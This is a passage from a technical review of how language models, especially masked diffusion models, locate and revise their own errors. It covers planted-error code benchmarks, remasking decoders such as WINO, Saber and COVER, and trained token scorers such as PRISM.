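An autoregressive model can also use new context by writing a correction after the error. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this, but only in a few cases. They suspected that self-correction is rare because the published text in training data seldom includes the author's discarded drafts, so models learn to treat text already written as correct. They suggested fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct solution.

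Reasoning models offer a more general way around the problem, because reinforcement learning trains them to write out their working before they answer. Von Rütte grants that they may avoid the difficulty of a hard first step. Ermon acknowledges that developers use this working to correct errors, and objects mainly to its cost and delay. The snowballing experiments tested models from 2023 and early 2024 that mostly answered first and explained afterwards, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models that reason before answering.

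The senator questions are the closest these experiments come to a test of factual recall. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered all 500 correctly, although neither could change a token once it was written. The facts had been available to both models, and their earlier errors came from writing the answer before the reasoning. The prompt alone is not a reliable fix, because on the composite questions both models again answered before working through the problem.

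When an autoregressive model corrects itself in writing, the wrong statement stays in the output unless the system hides the reasoning, and the correction takes extra tokens. A diffusion model can remove the error before producing the final text. Both methods depend on the model detecting the error. Kalai and colleagues include reasoning models in their analysis. Longer reasoning does not help a model recall a date it never learned.

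### Errors of commitment and errors of knowledge

An error of commitment occurs when the model's probabilities would favour the truth, given enough working or a neutral context, but the program has already fixed something else. An error of knowledge occurs when those probabilities favour a falsehood or no particular answer. If the arguments above are right, the same tests should give different results for the two kinds of error.

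| Test | Error of commitment | Error of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Put the claim to the model in a new session | The model rejects it | The model accepts it or guesses |
| Commit fewer tokens per step | Rarer, if parallel sampling caused it | No change |
| Write the working before the answer | Rarer | Little change |
| Allow revision | Rarer, if the model can detect the conflict | The falsehood stays, or another replaces it |
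| Compare common facts with rare ones | No strong link to frequency | More frequent for rare facts |

In the new session, GPT-4 rejected 323 of the 435 false claims it had made on the senator questions. By this test, about three quarters were errors of commitment, but Zhang and colleagues had designed the questions to provoke such errors. Ordinary factual questions may well produce a smaller share.

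Errors of knowledge can be guesses that vary between attempts or false answers that the model has learned and repeats. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Re-predicting such a date would probably produce another wrong one, although the system could at least use the low confidence at that position as a signal to decline to answer. A learned false answer is harder to catch because the model gives it every time with high confidence.

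The most informative experiment would compare models trained on the same data, with and without revision, on long answers whose parts depend on one another and on short questions about rare facts. Revision should reduce contradictions in the long answers, as well as false claims that follow from an early error. It should make almost no difference to accuracy on the short questions. If revision clearly improved answers about rare facts without increasing refusals, that would be evidence against the account given here.

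## Tests of whether a model can recognise wrong tokens

Before a model can revise its text, it has to identify which committed tokens are wrong, a task called error localisation. A common approach relies on the model's own confidence. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes a simple detector that remasks a committed token whenever its current probability falls below a threshold. A variant does so when the probability drops from one step to the next. Such detectors work only if wrong tokens tend to have lower probabilities than correct ones.

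### Why standard training does not teach it

The masked diffusion loss excludes visible tokens, but the network still outputs probabilities at their positions. If a response contains "born in Paris" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, training has not tied that number to whether the word is correct. The network can also produce a high probability by copying "Paris" from its input. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) gives the same explanation and calls error detection from these probabilities unreliable in practice.

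Training does shape confidence at masked positions, so a decoder could get a better-founded estimate for "Paris" by masking the word and running the network again. But checking every token this way takes one run per token. Reading all the confidences from a single run takes much less compute, but it relies on outputs at unmasked positions, which the loss ignored.

### The Code Revision Benchmark

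In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the snowballing experiments, directly measured how well models locate errors. They used code, where running a program's tests shows whether it is correct, and planted errors in the reference solutions to four sets of Python exercises: HumanEval, MBPP and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

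In each solution, they swapped between one and five tokens for others of the same kind and length. An operator such as `==` might become `!=`. An identifier (the name of a variable or function) became another name from the same function, so `range(2, n - 1)` might become `range(2, k - 1)`. A literal (here, a number written in the code) became another number from the same function. They then ran the altered programs and kept only those that failed their tests. This removed about a tenth of the programs with one swapped token and left roughly 3,200 for each model.

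The model receives the complete program and may change only the body of the function, not its name, inputs or description. In one refinement step, the decoder masks every token in the body with a confidence of 0.9 or less, and the network predicts those tokens again. If $c_i$ is the confidence in the token at position $i$ and $E$ is the set of wrong positions, the confidence gap is

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin E} c_i \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in E} c_i$$

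The top-1 hit rate is the share of programs in which the token with the lowest confidence is wrong. The top-5 hit rate is the share with at least one wrong token among the five with the lowest confidence. If a body of 56 tokens, about the average here, contained one wrong token, picking one token at random would find it 2% of the time, and picking five would find it 9% of the time. Pass@1 is the share of programs that pass all their tests after refinement.

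Open-dCoder is a small code model adapted, like Dream, from an autoregressive Qwen2.5 model. The results for programs with one wrong token were as follows.

| Model | Gap | Top-1 hit rate | Top-5 hit rate | Pass@1, one step | Pass@1, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 0.178 | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.596 |
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 0.094 | 0.590 | 0.776 | 0.732 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 0.147 | 0.509 | 0.143 | 0.251 |

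All three models do better than chance, so their confidence carries some information about errors. But for each model, the token with the lowest confidence is correct in more than 80% of programs.

Unfamiliar code is unlikely to explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues also had each model write HumanEval solutions, kept the correct ones and planted a single error in each. No model repaired more than 58% of these errors, and Dream's repair rate fell from 52.8% after one step to 42.7% after four.

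Another open diffusion model, Fast-dLLM-v2-7B, ranked tokens much more accurately. On HumanEval programs with one to five wrong tokens, its top-1 hit rate was 0.622, compared with 0.175 for LLaDA and 0.101 for Dream.

Nor does repairing planted errors require diffusion. The autoregressive model gpt-4.1-nano, prompted to write out the corrected function without seeing any test results, fixed 80.2% of the programs with one wrong token, slightly more than Dream. It needed a median of 89 passes of the network, one after another, where Dream needed two. (Dream's passes each process the whole text, so the saving in computation is smaller than these counts suggest.)

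### How a large gap can coexist with poor ranking

Dream has by far the largest confidence gap of the three models but the lowest top-1 hit rate. This is possible because the gap compares averages, while the hit rate depends on the few correct tokens with the lowest confidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 55 correct tokens and one wrong one. The network assigns a confidence of 0.98 to 51 of the correct tokens, 0.05 to the other four, and 0.33 to the wrong token. The correct tokens average 0.91, so the gap is 0.58, about the same as Dream's. But four correct tokens have lower confidence than the wrong one, so the program counts as a miss in the top-1 rate and a hit in the top-5 rate.

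On HumanEval, Dream gave a randomly chosen correct token higher confidence than a wrong one about 92% of the time. At that rate, a 56-token function body with one wrong token would still contain about four correct tokens with lower confidence than the wrong one.

A model can have low confidence in a correct token because the token is unusual or because several others would have worked as well. In HumanEval+, for example, function bodies begin with a blank line. Across nine models, the first token of the body had the lowest confidence in 61.6% of these programs, although it was never the planted error.

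The ranking matters less when the decoder uses a threshold. In the invented program, a threshold of 0.9 masks the wrong token along with the four correct ones, and the repair succeeds if the network fills in all five correctly. This may be how Dream repairs the most programs after one step despite its poor ranking. However, masking a correct token risks replacing it with a wrong one, and further steps add to that risk. Zhang and colleagues say extra steps bring limited benefit because the models overwrite correct tokens while leaving real errors in place.

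Tracking confidence over several steps added little. Over five passes on HumanEval programs, the variance of confidence, its minimum, and the number of times a token changed were no better for finding errors than confidence in the first pass alone. Rising confidence was better, with a top-1 hit rate of 0.434 against 0.359, but it mostly picked out positions where the decoder had already replaced a token that had low confidence in the first pass.

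### Adding visible errors to the training loss

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to train on wrong visible tokens. The training program first masks part of the text as usual. It then replaces each remaining token, with a probability of 10%, by a random token from the vocabulary. With $x$ for the original text, $z$ for the corrupted version, $M$ for the masked positions and $N$ for the replaced ones, the loss for one example is

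$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ell_i \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)$$

The first term is the simplest form of the masked diffusion loss, and the LLaDA experiments keep LLaDA's own weighting of it. The second term is new and has weight $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose the training text is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". The program masks "born" and "1867" and replaces "Warsaw" with "piano". The first term trains the network to restore the two masked words. The second term is small only if the network gives "Warsaw" a high probability at the position of "piano", which leaves little probability for "piano". The five correct visible words contribute nothing to the loss.

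To isolate the effect of the new term, they fine-tuned two copies of Open-dCoder for 2,000 steps on the same code and with the same settings, one with the standard loss and one with the added term. They did the same with LLaDA-8B, training a small set of additional weights. Each program in the table has one wrong token. LLaDA's gap and hit rate come from HumanEval alone, and the samples differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

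| Model | Fine-tuning | Gap | Top-1 hit rate | Pass@1, one step | Pass@1, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | none | 0.105 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.263 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | standard loss | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.245 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | added term | 0.164 | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0.285 |
| LLaDA-8B | none | 0.265 | 0.165 | 0.551 | 0.595 |
| LLaDA-8B | standard loss | 0.402 | 0.152 | 0.600 | 0.609 |
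| LLaDA-8B | added term | 0.777 | 0.608 | 0.725 | 0.623 |

The effect at 0.5 billion parameters is small but consistent. Across three training runs per loss, the worst run with the added term beat the best run with the standard loss on all four measures. The decoder also masked slightly fewer tokens in the first step than with the other two versions, so the gain came from choosing better positions. More than 70% of the programs still remained broken.

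The change in LLaDA is much larger. After standard fine-tuning, LLaDA still gave the planted tokens an average probability of 0.57. With the added term, this fell to 0.19, while its preferred token at the same positions averaged 0.87, so it usually strongly favoured another token. The contrast between fine-tuning with and without the added term is somewhat smaller across all four sets of exercises than on HumanEval alone. Across the four sets, standard fine-tuning also raised the top-1 hit rate, from 0.173 to 0.393, and the added term raised it to 0.691.

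A scoring problem caused much of the fall from 0.725 to 0.623 with more steps. Both fine-tuned versions had learned to write code-block markers, and the scoring rule discarded everything after the first marker. After four steps, the version with the added term had put a marker at the start of 221 of the 511 HumanEval+ programs, so those programs counted as empty. Rescoring without the markers gives 0.732 after one step and 0.707 after four. A repeat on a second, openly available training set gave 0.741 and 0.726. At this size, the better detector made one refinement step much more effective, but further steps still didn't help.

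Both LLaDA and Open-dCoder were pretrained on large amounts of text. To study the loss without pretraining, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 37 million parameters from scratch on Sudoku puzzles and replaced 10% of the digits in completed grids with wrong ones. Average confidence in the correct digits was about 8 times that in the wrong ones with the standard loss, and more than 10,000 times with the added term. The network with the added term also repaired more grids, although the experimenters limited editing to a region that always contained every wrong digit. Sudoku is also a favourable case, because a wrong digit usually conflicts visibly with the rest of the grid.

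### Why correct tokens stay out of the loss

BERT is trained on correct visible tokens as well, which can teach the network to trust them. So is GIDD, a method by von Rütte and colleagues that mixes masks with uniform noise. But the right output for a correct visible token is the token already in the input, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to copy it. This raises the network's confidence in visible tokens generally, including some wrong ones, and the decoder reconsiders only tokens with confidence at or below 0.9.

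Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a third term for correct tokens to the loss for Open-dCoder. With this term, refinement ended without changing anything in 53% of programs, because no token fell below the confidence threshold in the first step. Without it, this happened in 44% of programs. Pass@1 fell from 0.204 after one step to 0.182 after four with the third term, and rose from 0.197 to 0.205 without it. These differences are modest and come from one training run for each version of the loss. They also depend on the decoder. GIDD's decoder can change any token at any step without a confidence threshold, so the result doesn't show that GIDD's loss is wrong for GIDD.

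### Generation from scratch

Although one of the fine-tuned versions of LLaDA became far better at finding planted errors, neither became better at writing programs. The original model solved 28.0% of the HumanEval+ problems when it wrote the function itself, and both fine-tuned versions solved 7.3%. On MBPP+, the original solved 52.9%, the version with the standard loss 27.0% and the version with the added term 24.6%. Fine-tuning on the second training set also left both versions well below the original. Since the two losses gave similar results, the decline probably comes from the fine-tuning they share rather than the added term. Differences in output format may exaggerate the decline.

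Results for other models were more favourable. Open-dCoder with the added term solved 21% of HumanEval+, up from 17%, but did worse than the original on MBPP. The clearest gain came on ParallelBench, the set of list operations on which models make errors by committing several tokens at once. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA2.0-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model, on examples of these tasks. On the four tasks with many valid answers, such as shuffling a list, allowing remasking raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.62 when the model was trained with the added term, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.45 when it was trained with the standard loss. The model makes these errors itself, but many of them, such as a name that appears twice in a shuffled list, can be recognised from the text alone.

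### Planted errors and factual errors

Most of the planted errors are random, unlike a model's own errors. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark, which takes each wrong token from the original Open-dCoder's top five predictions. For example, `distance < threshold` might become `distance >= threshold`, which reads like normal code and is wrong only given the function's description. On this version, the top-1 hit rate of the model trained with the added loss term fell from 0.222 to 0.129, and its lead over the model trained with the standard loss shrank by about half.

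The false claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris resembles the plausible swaps more than the random ones, but it is even harder to recognise. To make each plausible swap, the experimenters replaced the original token with the model's highest-ranked alternative. The original had usually ranked first, so the model would have restored it if the decoder had masked the position. The planted errors therefore resemble errors of commitment. In an error of knowledge, the model would rank the false word first. A model that cannot find planted errors is unlikely to find its own false statements, but success on planted errors is little evidence that it can find errors of knowledge.

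Of the planted errors, wrong numbers are the most similar to a wrong date or quantity, and they were the hardest to find. LLaDA with the added term had a top-1 hit rate of 0.801 for identifiers but only 0.355 for numbers. After one step, it repaired fewer wrong numbers than the original model on three of the four sets of exercises. A program's description often helps determine the right number, but the text around a stranger's year of birth usually doesn't.

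The benchmark also places each error in a program that is otherwise correct. When Open-dCoder wrote 940 programs that failed their tests, none of the three versions could repair more than one of them. Half of these programs were at least 59 token changes away from the reference solution, so the test is a poor measure of localisation. It does show that a small model's failures are rarely caused by just a few wrong tokens. Similarly, when a model has elaborated on a false statement, correcting one word leaves the elaboration in place.

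A correction must also fit the existing token positions, because the decoder can refill a masked position but cannot add or remove one. This problem doesn't arise in the benchmark, where replacements are the same length as the originals, but in prose a true name may take more tokens than the false one it should replace.

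## Experiments with remasking added at decoding time

A decoding program can remask committed tokens and have the network predict them again, and researchers have written several such programs that work on existing models without retraining. ReMDM, the sampler by Wang and colleagues, picks the tokens at random in its basic form. Three later methods, WINO, Saber and COVER, pick them by confidence, although confidence is a weak guide to which tokens are wrong.

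### The ReMDM reverse step

In standard masked diffusion, a visible token stays visible as the masking level falls from $t$ to $s$. ReMDM instead turns it back into a mask with probability $\sigma$. If nothing else changed, too many masks would be left at level $s$, so the program also has to fill masks faster. For a position whose original token is $x_0$, the two rules are

$$P(x_s = \mathrm{M} \mid x_t = x_0) = \sigma, \qquad P(x_s = x_0 \mid x_t = \mathrm{M}) = \frac{t - s + \sigma(1-t)}{t}$$

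With $\sigma = 0$, the second probability is $1 - s/t$, as in the standard process. The additional term, $\sigma(1-t)$, is the share of all positions that the program has just reopened. The probability that a position is visible at level $s$ is then

$$(1-\sigma)(1-t) + t\cdot\frac{t - s + \sigma(1-t)}{t} = 1 - s$$

The terms with $\sigma$ cancel, so remasking does not change the noise level. With 100 positions, $t = 0.5$, $s = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the remasking sampler on average remasks 5 of the 50 visible tokens and fills 15 of the 50 masks, leaving 60 positions visible. The standard sampler remasks none and fills 10, which also leaves 60 visible.

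The remasking probability cannot exceed $s/(1-t)$, because above that value the probability of filling a mask would be greater than one. In the last step $s$ is zero, so the program fills every remaining mask and remasks no tokens.

During generation, the sampler again uses the network's prediction in place of the original token. The derivation therefore guarantees that the network receives about as many masks as it did in training at the same level, but not that the visible tokens are correct. Wang and colleagues also show that the training objective for this process is the standard one with its terms weighted differently, and they use this to justify applying the sampler to existing models.

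When $\sigma$ is the same for all positions, the program remasks correct and wrong tokens at the same rate and depends on the network to restore the correct ones and change the wrong ones. One variant is more likely to remask tokens that had low confidence when the program chose them.

### What ReMDM gained from more steps

Wang and colleagues tested the sampler on a small model (169 million parameters) that Sahoo and colleagues had trained on web pages. The model generated texts of 1,024 tokens without a prompt. Wang and colleagues evaluated them with MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and gives higher scores for both quality and variety. An autoregressive model with the same architecture scored 0.760.

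| Denoising steps | Standard sampler | ReMDM |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.015 | 0.057 |
| 512 | 0.031 | 0.350 |
| 1,024 | 0.042 | 0.403 |
| 2,048 | 0.037 | 0.610 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.656 |

The standard sampler does not benefit from more than 1,024 steps because it fills each of the 1,024 positions only once, so most additional steps change nothing. ReMDM can use those steps to revise tokens it has already filled in.

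The results depend heavily on the remasking schedule. In runs with 1,024 steps or more, the program first filled 90% of the positions without remasking. It then held the masking level constant for a long stretch, remasking 2% of the visible tokens (about 18) in each step and filling about as many masks. When it instead remasked throughout, the score rose from 0.355 to 0.474, then fell to 0.353 at 4,096 steps.

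Too much remasking ruined the text. With the remasking probability capped at 20%, another language model assigned the output very high probability, but variety collapsed and MAUVE fell to 0.02. One extreme output repeated the word "love" over and over. One likely cause is that the program excluded the least probable tokens at every prediction, so each round of re-prediction narrowed the text further.

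Random remasking also works well on logic puzzles. In *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026) alternate random remasking with re-prediction. They offer a version that needs no training and a way of training the network on its own errors. They report accuracy above 97% on hard Sudoku puzzles and above 99% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, and find that accuracy rises steadily each time they multiply the number of steps. As in the earlier Sudoku tests, errors in these puzzles are relatively easy to find.

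ReMDM did badly on code when *Saber* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested it on LLaDA-8B. It solved 20.7% of the HumanEval problems in 128 steps, while committing the two most confident guesses per step, with no remasking, solved 34.8% in the same number of steps.

### WINO

The confidence-based methods are meant to remask only doubtful tokens. This requires a token's leave-one-out confidence, which is its probability given the rest of the text when the token itself is hidden. WINO (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Wide-In, Narrow-Out*) approximates this confidence for a whole block in the same forward pass that fills the masked positions.

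1. The program appends a second block to the text, made up entirely of masks. Each of these shadow masks has the same position number as one position in the block that the program is filling.
2. The network processes everything together. The ordinary positions ignore the shadow masks. A shadow mask can draw on the whole text except the token at its own position.
3. The program commits every ordinary guess with a confidence above a lenient threshold, between 0.5 and 0.7.
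4. It remasks every committed token to which the corresponding shadow mask gives a probability below a stricter threshold, 0.9 in the original experiments.

If the block contains "born in Paris", the model uses the shadow mask for "Paris" to predict the word at that position from the surrounding words. If this prediction gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.4, the program remasks the position. The program can remask only a limited number of tokens per step, because otherwise it could commit and remask the same tokens forever.

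The shadow prediction still depends partly on the token. In a network with many layers, the internal states at neighbouring positions contain some information about "Paris", and the shadow mask uses those states.

### Saber and COVER

Saber remasks tokens whose confidence has fallen. At each step, it averages the confidence that all committed tokens had when it committed them, and accepts every new guess that reaches this average. It then recomputes the confidence of the older tokens with the new ones in place and remasks those with the largest drops since the previous step. The number it remasks is a fixed fraction of the number it has just committed, with a minimum of one. For example, if the confidence of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after "Poland" appears nearby, "Paris" is a strong candidate for remasking. Saber uses confidence scores at visible positions, where standard training leaves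 them unreliable.

Remasking a token removes it as context for the other blanks. *Stop the Flip-Flop* (Xiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this side effect with a method called COVER. For each position, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, through which other positions get its content. COVER masks the tokens being checked but supplies their keys and values from the previous step, so other positions can still use them as context. When the network predicts a checked token again, COVER uses a mask's key and value for that position, so the network cannot just copy the old token.

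The program keeps the token if the new prediction agrees with it. If the prediction differs and has high confidence, the program replaces the token directly, and otherwise it remasks the position. To choose which tokens to check, it ranks them by

$$\text{score}_j = -\log p_j \cdot \frac{1 + a_j}{1 + b_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the token, $a_j$ is the attention that the remaining blanks give to it, and $b_j$ is the attention that it gives to newly committed tokens. The ranking favours doubtful tokens on which many blanks depend, and avoids tokens whose stored vectors are about to go out of date.

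### Original claims and a stronger baseline

All three papers report that their method is several times faster than committing one token per step, usually with equal or higher accuracy. On GSM8K, WINO raised LLaDA's accuracy from 73.2% to 75.8%, and COVER raised it from 74.9% to 77.3%. Saber raised LLaDA's HumanEval score from 43.3% to 45.1%, a difference of three problems out of 164.

These methods let the program both commit a variable number of tokens per step and reopen tokens. To separate the two changes, Frković and colleagues used Fast-dLLM as the baseline, which commits every guess above a threshold and never remasks. They ran LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two coding sets (HumanEval and MBPP), with responses of 256 tokens. For each method, they varied the main setting, such as the threshold for committing a guess, and plotted accuracy against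 the number of network runs to compare the methods at their best and at equal compute.

With blocks of 32 tokens, WINO's best accuracy was on average about 0.4 points above the baseline's best for LLaDA and 0.5 points above it for Dream. These differences are small compared with the sampling error. At 40% accuracy on 164 HumanEval problems, for example, the standard error is 3.8 points, although the error in a difference is smaller when both methods attempt the same problems. COVER lost about 0.7 points on LLaDA and gained 0.8 on Dream, while Saber did not consistently improve accuracy. WINO also took up to 1.3 times as long as the baseline at the same threshold, because each run of the network also processes the shadow block.

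With blocks of 128 tokens, WINO's average gain was larger, about 1.3 points for LLaDA and 1.5 for Dream, but it took up to 1.7 times as long to run. COVER gained 0.8 points on LLaDA but lost 5.7 on Dream, and Saber scored slightly below the baseline on both. Even WINO was less accurate with these long blocks than Fast-dLLM was with short ones.

Hong and colleagues used blocks of 128 tokens in their main experiments. Their GSM8K results for LLaDA, which include a version of WINO without remasking, agree well with the re-evaluation.

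| Block length | Decoding method | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | One token per step | 73.2% | 256 |
| 128 | Threshold of 0.6, no remasking | 70.3% | 35 |
| 128 | Threshold of 0.9, no remasking | 72.3% | 81 |
| 128 | WINO | 75.8% | 42 |
| 256 | One token per step | 34.3% | 256 |
| 256 | WINO | 58.2% | 39 |

Most of the speed comes from the threshold, since both versions without remasking are already far faster than one token per step. The accuracy gain comes from remasking, which adds 3.5 points to the better of the two. Frković and colleagues found almost the same gain, 3.6 points, on this benchmark and block length.

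Remasking repairs part of the damage done by long blocks, but a user can avoid most of that damage by choosing shorter ones. LLaDA's accuracy falls sharply when one block covers the whole response, as *Roll Out and Roll Back* (2026) also reports. This happens because the model is too confident in end-of-text tokens, a problem that short blocks largely prevent. At a block length of 32, Fast-dLLM reaches about 80% on GSM8K in roughly 50 network runs, compared with 75.8% for WINO at a block length of 128.

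Longer blocks could help revision by letting WINO revise tokens further back, but this is probably not the main reason for its larger gain at a block length of 128. If it were, WINO should be more accurate at 128 than unmasking alone is at 32, and it is not.

On code, the threshold accounts for even more of the reported gains. Hong and colleagues reported that WINO scored 4.3 points higher on HumanEval than decoding one token per step, but it scored 1.2 points lower than a tuned Fast-dLLM at the same block length. Dong and colleagues did compare Saber with Fast-dLLM using parallel decoding, and Saber scored 5.5 points higher on HumanEval, but they ran Fast-dLLM at only one setting. At a block length of 128, Saber scored 4.3 points lower than the best of several Fast-dLLM settings.

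In an ablation in the Saber paper, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 45.1% to 35.2% without remasking. The version without remasking also committed tokens much more aggressively, using 66 steps instead of the full method's 119, so the comparison does not separate the effect of remasking from that of slower decoding.

### Tokens that return unchanged

Remasking a token achieves nothing if the network then predicts the same token again, which Xiang and colleagues call a flip-flop. On HumanEval and MATH-500 combined, they found that only 11% of WINO's remaskings changed the token in LLaDA, and 3% in Dream. For Saber the figures were 0.6% and 1.0%, although it remasked more than 60 times per response.

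For COVER, 78% and 76% of revisions changed a token, but these figures favour COVER because they exclude tokens that it checks and keeps. COVER changed fewer tokens in total than WINO. With Dream, it made 24 effective revisions across all 164 HumanEval problems, compared with WINO's 142. So few changes leave little room for revision to raise accuracy, whatever their effect on speed.

Frković and colleagues confirmed the pattern for WINO across a range of settings. Between 75% and 90% of remasked positions returned to the same token in LLaDA, and between 80% and 95% did in Dream. The rate was almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong; on MBPP, it was 81.9% in both cases.

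This is partly because WINO uses a threshold. A token with a leave-one-out probability of 0.6 falls below the threshold but is still the most likely token at its position, since the others share the remaining 0.4. Unless the context changes before the position is filled again, the network will choose the same token. In the example from the first section, WINO would remask "Paris" at a confidence of 0.70, and the network would write "Paris" again.

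The threshold is only part of the problem. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully in a variant of WINO that remasked a token only if the shadow mask's top prediction was a different token. Frković and colleagues then looked for problems in other parts of the method.

- They replaced the shadow predictions with true leave-one-out predictions, which took about 14 times as many network runs. On HumanEval, accuracy stayed about the same. The two kinds of prediction agreed on the likeliest token more than 96% of the time.
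- They remasked neighbouring tokens too, or tokens committed in the same or the next step, in case these were holding the old token in place. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, and flip-flops often became more frequent.
- They sampled at random at reopened positions instead of taking the likeliest token. This lowered the flip-flop rate only slightly and did not raise accuracy.

They conclude that the model itself is the limit, because its probabilities at the remasked position strongly favour the original token. Their closer analysis covers only WINO, so it leaves open whether ReMDM has the same difficulty. A better detector alone would not change what the network predicts after remasking. If a token that keeps returning is wrong, it looks like an error of knowledge in the terms used earlier, but many of these tokens are probably right.

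Hiding the token during the check was also important in these experiments. When WINO used the network's ordinary confidence at visible positions instead of the shadow predictions, it did no better than unmasking alone. This fits the tests with planted errors, where error localisation was weak. Another method, CORE, measures how much a token's probability changes when the program masks parts of its context. As *Targeted Remasking* (2026) notes, this requires additional network runs, while an ordinary probability requires none. PRISM and similar methods instead train a model to detect its errors.

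### Where remasking helps more

The results so far come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Random sampling sometimes commits a token to which the network assigns low probability. Remasking should be better at correcting such errors, because the network already assigns a higher probability to another token.

Frković and colleagues tested this with LLaDA, using blocks of 32 tokens and a sampling temperature of 0.8 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common). Averaged over the four benchmarks, WINO's first-attempt accuracy was about 2.6 points higher than Fast-dLLM's. WINO reopened only about 4% of positions, and the network had been unusually uncertain at these. On MATH-500, their average entropy fell from 1.15 when WINO first committed a token to 0.43 when it committed the final one.

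WINO also reduced the variety of the model's answers. When the model had 64 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer, WINO's advantage shrank to about 0.7 points. Remasking steers the output away from unusual choices, including some that might have led to a correct solution, and towards more probable text. At a temperature of 1.5, the gains were smaller, at 1.6 points for one attempt and 0.3 for 64.

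WINO did best with dUltra, a system that has learned when to commit tokens. A small added network gives each blank a probability of being ready, and the program commits a token there with that probability. dUltra is fast, reaching about 80% on GSM8K in around 20 network runs. Adding WINO raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average and took only two more runs. A program that commits tokens this quickly probably leaves more errors for remasking to correct.

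Reinforcement learning can also be used to choose which tokens to remask. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) left LLaDA-8B unchanged and trained a separate policy with about 0.3 million parameters to commit, keep or remask tokens, rewarding it when the final answer was correct. Their policy scored highest among the methods they compared, at 4 to 32 network runs in mathematics and 8 to 16 in code. Because the policy learns both when to commit and when to remask, these scores alone don't show how much remasking contributed. They do suggest that an unchanged model can do better than it does with hand-written confidence rules when network runs are limited.

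### The closest tests of factual accuracy

None of the four benchmarks in the re-evaluation measures factual hallucination. Mathematics problems supply the facts needed to solve them, and coding benchmarks check whether programs pass their tests. A change in these scores, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show whether a method makes factual writing, such as biographies, more accurate.

Hong and colleagues tested WINO on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, and reported that accuracy rose from 59.1% to 81.2% on the easier set and from 51.9% to 73.9% on the harder one. The baseline again decoded one token per step in blocks of 128, a setting in which LLaDA is unreliable. The comparison did not include a version that uses the threshold without remasking, so these scores cannot show whether revision corrected scientific errors or only helped the model finish its answers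 properly. The questions also list the correct answer among the options.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing hallucination when they ran LLaDA-8B on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. The model first filled 28 of the 32 positions in each answer. At each of the next 32 steps, it remasked the four lowest-confidence tokens and filled four masks, and then it completed the answer. The score was the answer's word overlap with correct reference answers minus its overlap with plausible wrong ones. It rose from 27.1 to 29.5 on single words and from 30.1 to 31.8 on word pairs, and the gains were statistically significant over 20 repetitions.

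This is modest evidence that remasking can make answers more truthful. However, word overlap also depends on phrasing, and the 2.4-point rise cannot be converted into a number of false statements avoided. The experiment also used random sampling, where remasking can help by undoing unlucky choices. Greedy decoding might have avoided many of those choices, so the gain may not carry over to LLaDA's usual way of answering.

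## Experiments with models trained to revise their output

Remasking improved existing models only slightly, partly because the network's confidence is a poor predictor of errors and partly because the network usually restores the same token. Training can address both problems. PRISM and RemeDi train a network to score each token it has written, and NAVIRA changes how the decoding program uses such scores. ProSeCo trains the network to correct its own complete drafts. GIDD and SCDD mix masks with uniform noise during training. LLaDA2.1 uses the same kind of noise in models of up to 100 billion parameters.

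### Learning a score for each token

PRISM adds a small output head to an existing masked diffusion model and trains it to score visible tokens. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, define the score of the token $y^i$ in a partly filled text $y$ as

$$g_i(y) = P\left(x^i = y^i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ masked}\right)$$

where $x^i$ is the token that a real text has at that position. WINO's shadow masks approximate the model's own version of this probability. PRISM's target is the probability in real text.

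To create a training example, the program masks part of a real text and the model fills in one of the blanks. If the text is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" and the model fills in "Paris" for the city, the head receives the sentence with "Paris" in place and should output 0. If the model fills in "Warsaw", the head should output 1. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the output equals the average label for that input. Masking "Paris" again gives the same text the model was given when it filled in the blank, so the average label is the share of real texts with this context in which "Paris" is the right word. This is the score defined above.

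This argument does not depend on how good the model's guesses are, so with unlimited data even a poor model would yield correct scores. In practice, the head shares the network's internal states and learns from limited data. Kim and colleagues found that the scores of a 170-million-parameter model closely matched the probabilities it gave to the same tokens when they were masked. They take this as evidence of good calibration, but it also suggests that the head mostly learns a more efficient way to compute the network's own leave-one-out confidence. If the network wrongly favours "Paris", the score for "Paris" will probably be high.

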